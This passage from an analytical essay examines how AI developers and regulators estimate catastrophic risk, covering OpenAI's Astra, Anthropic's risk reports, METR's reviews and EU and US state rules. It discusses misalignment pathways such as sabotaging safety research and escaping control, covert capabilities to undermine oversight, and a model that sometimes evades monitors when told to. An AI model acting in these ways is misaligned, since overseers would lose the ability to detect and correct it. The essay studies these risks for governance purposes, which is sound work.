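| Attackers can't get dangerous help | 91.5% refusals in cyber tests, with filters behind them | Attackers can retry and share what works |
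| Astra won't attack systems unasked | No attempts in OpenAI's tests with tempting targets | Behaviour may differ in other settings |
| Monitors will stop it if it does | Classifiers cover all use with tools | Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to |
| Only trusted people get the strongest functions | Access starts with a small group of testers | A trusted account can fall into the wrong hands |

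The layout makes it easier to see where the argument is weak. The third claim matters most if the second is wrong, so a reviewer could ask for a test in which the model both misbehaves and tries to hide it. A reviewer given a list of test scores would be less likely to think of asking for that test.

A safety case still needs a standard for "acceptably safe". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody must still decide how much risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI uses "sufficiently minimized" as its standard, the safety case will be better organised than the September announcement but no more precise about the risk.

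OpenAI doesn't claim to match the rigour of safety cases for aircraft or reactors. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says such rigour is hard to achieve because models behave unexpectedly at each new level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these first guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not internal use or public release. The November account covers training, internal use and public release, but it describes a process, which gives outsiders much less to examine than a completed safety case for a named model would.

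OpenAI still supports capability thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, its leaders want AI companies to adopt a common set of thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They propose basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other tests. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

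Monitoring is a sensible choice after Astra, but perplexity seems a step backwards from the cyber tests because it measures general ability, which is much further from any particular harm than a working exploit is. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

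## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

OpenAI makes decisions one model at a time, by judging whether each has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic worked in a similar way until February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3 of the policy, it publishes a report every three to six months on the catastrophic risk from all its activities combined. These reports are closer to an estimate of total risk than anything OpenAI published about Astra. But Anthropic states its conclusions in phrases such as "very low", and it withholds some of the evidence behind them.

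### What version 3 changed

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards the company didn't have, and to stay paused until it had them, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3 ended this commitment. The argument for ending it is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones continue. The objection is that a promise to stop matters most when competition gives the company a strong reason not to.

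Anthropic now weighs risks against benefits. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company judged its risks low and concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that staying in business at the frontier lets it do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI.

A cost-benefit test depends on the size of the risk much more than a pause rule does. A company can apply a pause rule by answering yes-or-no questions about what a model can do and whether the safeguards are ready. To weigh risks against benefits, it has to know roughly how large the risks are. If a catastrophe would kill ten million people, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of it means 10 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-a-thousand chance means 10,000. Many people would call either chance "very low", but benefits that justify accepting the first might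 not justify accepting the second.

Anthropic's risk reports cover more than its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. They cover safeguards as well as the models' abilities, and they include models that only Anthropic's staff can use. The August report covers one of these, called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than the company's best released model. A process that began only when a company wanted to release a model would have missed Model 2.

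Anthropic also separates marginal risk from absolute risk, but it uses "absolute" in an unusual sense. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

This definition deals with a problem that arises when companies count each other's models in the baseline. In the earlier example of two similar models, each developer could report an increase of zero, but under Anthropic's definition of absolute risk, both would have to report the full 0.20 percentage points. The definition still doesn't give the industry's actual total risk, because other developers may have weaker safeguards or more capable models. Anthropic's February summary gives only one rating for each kind of risk, so its readers can't compare marginal risk with absolute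 risk.

### The ratings in February and August

In its February report, Anthropic rated four categories of catastrophic risk. Its second report, published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July.

| Category | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
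| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher, but not above low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change reported |

The misalignment category concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Automated research could speed up science enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or a model with dangerous goals could exploit the speed-up. Of the two weapons categories, the one for known weapons covers the danger from individuals and small groups with limited resources, and the one for novel weapons covers the danger from better-funded teams with experts.

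The August report has no separate category for cyberattacks, which put Astra in OpenAI's most dangerous category. In his commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but finds the omission odd in practice. Because cyberattacks are left out, readers can't treat the four ratings together as the total risk from Anthropic's models.

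Axios reports that Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for raising the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, Anthropic also raised it because it had become less certain, though it thought its claims still supported "very low" for the risks it had analysed. This is reasonable, since an estimate near zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. However, the two ratings alone don't show whether Anthropic thinks the danger has grown or trusts its old estimate less.

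The category also changed between the two reports. In February, it included harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He objects that recent failures at OpenAI caused a lot of incidental harm even though no model was trying to do damage. The August version also covers "significantly harmful" outcomes, while February's covered "catastrophic" ones. Excluding mistakes should lower the estimate and including lesser harms should raise it, so the new definition could explain part of the move from "very low" to "low".

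Between the two reports, Anthropic's wording shifted in smaller ways. In an April update about its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the August report made "low" the official rating for misalignment.

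Outside readers also confuse the phrases. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is the source for the higher rating on known weapons. It also says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", although Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also gives the August rating as "low", so at least three of the four ratings rose.

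### The misalignment calculation

In August, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment almost as an equation. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards, and divides this into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + deliberate risk.

*Covered risk* comes from unintended misalignment that causes harm through one of eight pathways Anthropic has analysed. Two pathways involve interfering with safety research, two involve helping future misaligned models, two involve escaping the company's control, and two involve doing harm inside other AI companies or governments. *Uncovered risk* comes from unintended misalignment that causes harm through any other pathway. *Deliberate risk* comes from misalignment that a person or another AI model introduced on purpose.

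Anthropic then splits the covered risk by type:

covered risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment.

Misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think that it probably exists. *Pervasive* misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, so training or testing ought to reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only in particular conditions, which testers could plausibly miss. Each of the three terms is a product:

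chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

Mowshowitz points out that these equations are true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure the terms. They are still a useful checklist. A critic has to explain which harm is larger than Anthropic thinks, or which safeguard is less likely to prevent it. Asserting that models are misaligned isn't enough, because Anthropic already accepts that they sometimes are.

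Anthropic claims that things are low, likely or unlikely, without giving the numbers a calculation would use. Its claims amount to the following ratings.

| Type | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Share that nobody prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

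"Very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied until a reader replaces them with numbers. This example compares two readers who do so, using invented figures. It measures harm as the chance that the misalignment would lead to a particular catastrophe if nobody intervened.

| Type | Optimistic reader | Pessimistic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.01% × 10% = 0.001% | 100% × 1% × 20% = 0.2% |
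| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% × 10% × 30% = 0.003% | 5% × 50% × 40% = 1% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.02% × 10% = 0.002% | 2% × 20% = 0.4% |
| Covered risk | 0.006% | 1.6% |

Both readers could defend their figures as fair translations of Anthropic's words, yet the second total is more than 250 times the first. The gap is so wide because the differences multiply. For pervasive misalignment, the readers' estimates differ by a factor of 50 for the chance, a factor of five for the harm and only a third for prevention.

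The total also includes the uncovered risk and the deliberate risk, both of which Anthropic rates as low. The total can't be smaller than either of them, so it must be at least "low" even if the covered risk is very low. Mowshowitz makes this point about the deliberate risk alone. Several low risks can also add up to one that isn't low. If "low" meant under 1%, for example, three low risks of 0.9% each would total 2.7%.

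### Claims that depend on each other

Anthropic's most important claim, which doesn't appear in the equations, is that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic needs this claim because much of its case rests on not having seen severe misalignment, and that is more informative if models would have trouble hiding the evidence.

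Bayes' rule shows how much more. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that a new model has severe, pervasive misalignment, and thinks that testing would reveal it nine times out of ten. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If testing would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to 2.6%. The test result is clean in both cases, but the remaining risk is five times as high in the second.

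Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. That makes it a shared cause of error, like the electrical signal that both pumps needed in the toy reactor. Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument applies here. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the claim about covert capabilities is right, in which case the covered risk is the optimistic reader's 0.006%, and a 5% chance that it is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The combined figure is

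0.95 × 0.006% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.056%,

about nine times the optimistic estimate. Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which supports Anthropic's decision to choose the higher rating when it felt less certain.

Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in current models. He rejects the claim that people would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm if such misalignment existed. He argues that if Anthropic had missed misalignment that widespread, its picture of the model would be badly wrong, and it would be unlikely to have prevented the damage. For the optimistic reader, changing the unprevented share from 30% to 100% would raise the covered risk from 0.006% to 0.013%. The effect is modest because that reader thinks pervasive misalignment is so improbable.

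His more important objection concerns the eight pathways. Anthropic treats its analysis of them as a reason to believe that the uncovered risk is also low, but listing eight dangers and planning a defence against each teaches people little about a danger they didn't list. The early reactor estimates support him. Benjamin and colleagues found that the true early risk was four to ten times the risk analysts knew about, so unknown risk made up three quarters to nine tenths of the total. If AI resembled reactors in this respect, most of Anthropic's misalignment risk would be uncovered risk, for which it has the least evidence.

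### How readers interpret "very low"

Intelligence analysts had trouble with verbal ratings long before AI developers did. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they'd had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

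Kent proposed tying each phrase to a range of numbers, and large organisations later did this. American intelligence agencies use the scale in a directive called ICD 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own.

| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
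| Lowest category ("almost no chance" or "exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% | 0–1% |

American intelligence analysts would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale would call it "unlikely". Neither scale would help much with catastrophes. The hypothetical release added 0.02 percentage points of risk, which is below the bottom of the intelligence scale. The IPCC's lowest category would include it, along with everything from one in a hundred down to the one in a billion that aircraft regulators require.

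Readers may not use a definition even when it is published. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to interpret sentences from the panel's reports. The readers took the probability phrases to be much less extreme than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's when the numbers appeared beside the words.

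"Very low risk" is harder to interpret than "very unlikely", because risk includes severity. Somebody could call a 5% chance of a minor accident a very low risk but not use the phrase for a 0.1% chance of ten million deaths. Anthropic narrowed this down a little for sabotage in February, when it gave an example of the size of harm it had in mind, which was raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It gave no figure for how likely the sabotage was.

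"Very low but not negligible" seems a fair description of both a 1 in 100 chance of sabotage and a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the estimate could vary by a large factor. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe over some period is 10%, and sabotage would raise it to 15%. The expected increase is 0.05 percentage points if the chance of sabotage is 1 in 100, and 0.0005 points if it is 1 in 10,000. A limit of 0.01 points would allow the second increase but not the first.

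### METR's reviews of the February ratings

In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk as "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak.

METR then reviewed the part of the February report about automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research in any important field. Some of its evidence came from a survey of staff who used the model. In its May review, METR found that the survey was too small, and that its questions were too coarse and framed in a way that could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to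 questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

One missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague and all of them say no. With 95% confidence, at most about 18% of similar researchers would say yes. If only 14 had answered and the fifteenth would have said yes, including that answer would raise the upper limit to 28%. Even a unanimous group can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and neither limit accounts for that error.

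METR also objected to the logic, arguing that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it, and that a large speed-up might be dangerous by itself. Anthropic had shown that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research, which ruled out only the most extreme version of the threat.

On the published evidence alone, METR "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field in the months since its release. This evidence helps in judging the rating afterwards, but some of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Developers need an estimate they can defend before a release, and by METR's standard Anthropic hadn't published one.

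Anthropic planned changes to the section in response to the criticism, and METR updated its review in anticipation of them. The updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

### The November review

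By August, Anthropic was less confident about automated research. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga. Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it didn't believe AI had yet doubled its pace.

Anthropic's policy has an important threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic plans to have stronger protections in place by the time it reaches that threshold.

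Anthropic's own measurements differed on how far ahead Model 2 was. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on an internal capability index, or about a month of progress. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The second measure seems more relevant to the threshold, though a test score is still very different from a measured change in the speed of research.

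METR spent 11 weeks from mid-August examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The most concrete evidence was the growth in benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives this growth as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

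METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private one and other internal data. According to the news site KSL, it found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

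That is plausible, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm or refute it. Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, and Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the speed-up is 0.9, and AI's share of it is 0.72. By this rough method, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 for the ends of the interval.

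By contrast, a comparison with research done entirely without AI would give a higher figure, because Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI between March 2024 and October 2025. The August report also covered events only up to mid-July, while METR's estimate is for October, after Anthropic had trained two more internal models. The company could have crossed the threshold between those dates, but that wouldn't explain why METR found that the August report understated what was happening at the time.

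Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's findings. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

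### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, and could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

Readers of the public version can examine the benchmark trend and see how wide the interval is, but they can't follow most of the reasoning behind the 80% that METR attributes to AI. This figure largely determines how close Anthropic is to its threshold. If AI's share were 50%, the calculation above would give 1.45 times the old rate instead of 1.7, and if it were 100%, it would give 1.9. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power. Outsiders therefore can't check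 METR's conclusion that it had seen no major bottlenecks, which matters directly for whether progress will accelerate further.

METR accepts that this is a problem. In a statement reproduced in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on the Swiss site uncutnews.ch, it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders lose more by relying on a trusted reviewer's report when the evidence is this ambiguous, because a second group of reviewers might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

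McCandlish defended the redactions while accepting that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR had warned about. The second reason deserves some weight even from people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

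Anthropic has redacted its risk reports from the start. In an October 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) let METR see the hidden text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were justified. The contents page of the February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". In April, Anthropic said it removed text to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets. It could note beside each deletion which reason applied, which would give readers a little more information without revealing the text.

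More reviewers would also help. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but they give it access to their models, according to KSL. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some authority over the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so by the time of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. He has also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full November findings. Congress could read the evidence without publishing it, although its members would need expert help to interpret it.

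### The case for words

Anthropic had reasons to avoid numbers. It has no record of AI-caused catastrophes to calculate a frequency from, and several terms in its misalignment equation describe things nobody has ever seen. The Reactor Safety Study's one-in-a-billion figure for three control rods failing together looks more scientific than "very low" but is based on no more knowledge. Journalists and politicians would also probably repeat a number without the assumptions behind it.

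Reviewers can still seriously criticize a report that describes risk in words. METR found a miscounted answer and a gap in the logic of the February report, and Mowshowitz could object to the August argument claim by claim. Both would have had much less to examine if Anthropic had given only an unexplained estimate of 0.01%.

Describing a risk in words can completely hide disagreement about how large it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 77 people, the highest quarter of the epidemic forecasts were at least 200 times the lowest quarter. If the institute had asked for a phrase instead of a number, many people in both groups might have written "very low", and it would have reported a consensus.

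Anthropic could keep its phrases and attach a probability range to each. "Low" might mean a 0.1% to 1% chance of a stated harm over the next year, with a note on how confident the company is in that range. The range could be as wide as the evidence requires, and METR could check whether the evidence supported it. Anthropic would also have to decide whether the change from "very low" to "low" in August meant the risk had doubled or grown tenfold.

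## Who sets the limit: the EU code, US state laws and company frameworks

Anthropic can describe a risk as "low" without giving a number because no rule requires one. The European Union's code of practice and laws in California and New York make the biggest developers explain in writing how they manage the worst risks. But they let each developer choose what probability of harm to accept, or not choose one.

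### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly meaning large-scale risks to the public. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and the Commission could enforce the Act against them from 2 August 2026.

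Under the EU code's text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer starts by estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be numerical, with a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage. It can also be a single word such as "moderate", or a pair of phrases such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

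The developer then compares the risk with its own *acceptance criteria*. For the main risks, these must include *risk tiers*, which are levels defined by what a model can do. A developer may also include estimates of risk in the definition. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. Astra has reached the top of OpenAI's cyber scale, so OpenAI would have to add a tier to meet this condition.

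The comparison has to include a *safety margin* for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong, and the safeguards may fail. For example, if a tier begins at a score of 50% on a hacking test, the developer might treat a model that scores 40% as having reached it. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it does mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments. For early nuclear reactors, that record would have suggested a factor of four to ten.

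Under the EU code, a developer may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before putting a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

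The code therefore doesn't require a numerical probability. A developer can define a tier by a model's abilities, add a margin and call the harm "unlikely". That makes the overall risk hard to judge, because nobody can add a level of hacking ability to a level of biological knowledge. US rocket launch regulators could combine their limits because all were probabilities. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million, as Koessler and colleagues describe.

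The code requires one forecast that anyone who has access to the forecast can check later. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and they can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. A developer whose estimates were repeatedly wrong would have a record of the errors and could widen its safety margin accordingly.

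### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists these kinds as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's control. The law excludes risks from information that is already public.

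Because the limit applies to a "single incident", it leaves out harm that adds up across many smaller attacks. In the ransomware scenario, criminals collected a few dozen payments of about $100,000 each. Even if AI multiplied such attacks until they cost $10 billion a year, no attack on one small company would come close to the limit.

The figure of 50 people seems to have been a political choice. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the figure at more than 100. Unlike the final law, the draft also required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field.

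The definition's only test of likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A lawyer could argue that the hypothetical release adds a material risk, because it means 20 expected deaths a year, or an immaterial one, because it raises the yearly chance of the disaster by only 1 in 5,000. New York's RAISE Act originally had a stricter test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Few people would call a harm probable if its chance were 1 in 5,000. New York later amended the act, which now uses California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

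California and New York both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Polk says the framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but this does not require a full audit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

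In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, while the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic is $1 billion. Fining developers for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. Somebody might show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 0.01%, but the company could defend almost any decision if it had only promised to keep risk "acceptable".

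*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before regulators commit to rules that may not work. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government gains powers to check. According to the paper, the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). California's approach is a reasonable start, but it will produce little evidence about the likelihood of harm if developers never have to estimate it.

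Some companies define severe harm in similar terms, though the amounts differ.

| Source | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| California and New York | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Not stated |
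| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated |

An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic in California and at xAI but would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Grading the companies' own limits

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

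| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, were among the worst. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. The graders checked for a description of the harm to avoid, a probability attached to it, and a process for choosing the level. Meta scored 75% for describing the harm because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. No company scored more than 10% for attaching a probability, and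 almost all scored zero for the process. Google DeepMind's framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

The grades have limits, which the researchers mostly acknowledge. The grades measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document can score below a careless one with a long one. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers graded Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite.

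SaferAI's standard is also open to dispute. Its criteria come from a proposal based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where estimates rest on decades of records. Cohere's framework leaves out some risks on the grounds that studies of their likelihood are "limited in their methodological maturity". That may be a convenient excuse, but it also fairly describes much of the evidence. A low score for lacking a probability shows that a company has not set a limit on risk, but the company may not have been able to set a good one.

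### One restricted answer in twenty

xAI has a numerical limit, but it applies to the model's behaviour. A comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute reports that xAI's models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. They must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no company had a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a refusal rate above 99%. This seems harsh on xAI, whose limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 questions is easy to check and equivalent to a refusal rate above 95%.

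But the same answer rate can go with very different risks. These two models are invented, and each receives 10,000 restricted questions a year.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 4% | 8% |
| Answers a year | 400 | 800 |
| Chance that an answer leads to an epidemic | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.04% | 0.00008% |

Model X is 500 times more dangerous than Model Y because its answers are much more useful to an attacker, yet only Model X meets the limit. The answer rate also doesn't account for how many questions people ask or how often they try again after a refusal.

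To turn the answer rate into a limit on risk, xAI would need to estimate how many dangerous questions people ask and what they could do with the answers. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied its limits to particular threat scenarios or safeguards.

### Choosing the level

Even if a developer could estimate the risk well, somebody would still have to decide how much is too much. Koessler and colleagues found three common ways of deciding this in other industries: looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving; weighing costs against benefits; and copying another industry's limit, which most regulators seem to have done.

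Copying existing risk limits gives contradictory answers for AI. Many regulators limit the risk to any one person to about one in a million a year. The hypothetical release causes 20 expected deaths a year among eight billion people, or 1 in 400 million per person, so it easily meets that limit. But regulators also limit the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of killing 1,000 people as unacceptable. The release has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 100,000, so it fails by a wide margin. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are stricter, and set the unacceptable level for 1,000 deaths at one in a billion. Regulators wrote these rules for activities in one country, and it isn't obvious how to scale them to a product used worldwide.

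Weighing costs and benefits avoids borrowing a numerical limit, but somebody has to put a value on the benefits. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than it earns for the developer. Revenue can also come from uses that benefit only the developer.

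The cost of extra safety also matters. Suppose a better filter would halve the increase from the hypothetical release, from 0.02 to 0.01 percentage points, preventing 10 expected deaths a year. If society values preventing a death at $10 million, the filter is worth $100 million a year. A simple cost-benefit test would reject the filter if it cost $150 million. Under the British principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", the developer would probably still have to buy the filter, because a developer can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

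The choice also depends on whether it seems worse to block a safe model, which a strict limit will sometimes do, or to let a dangerous one through, which a loose limit will sometimes do. If the risk estimate is a range, a cautious regulator would compare the top of the range with the limit, while one more worried about losing the model's benefits might use the middle.

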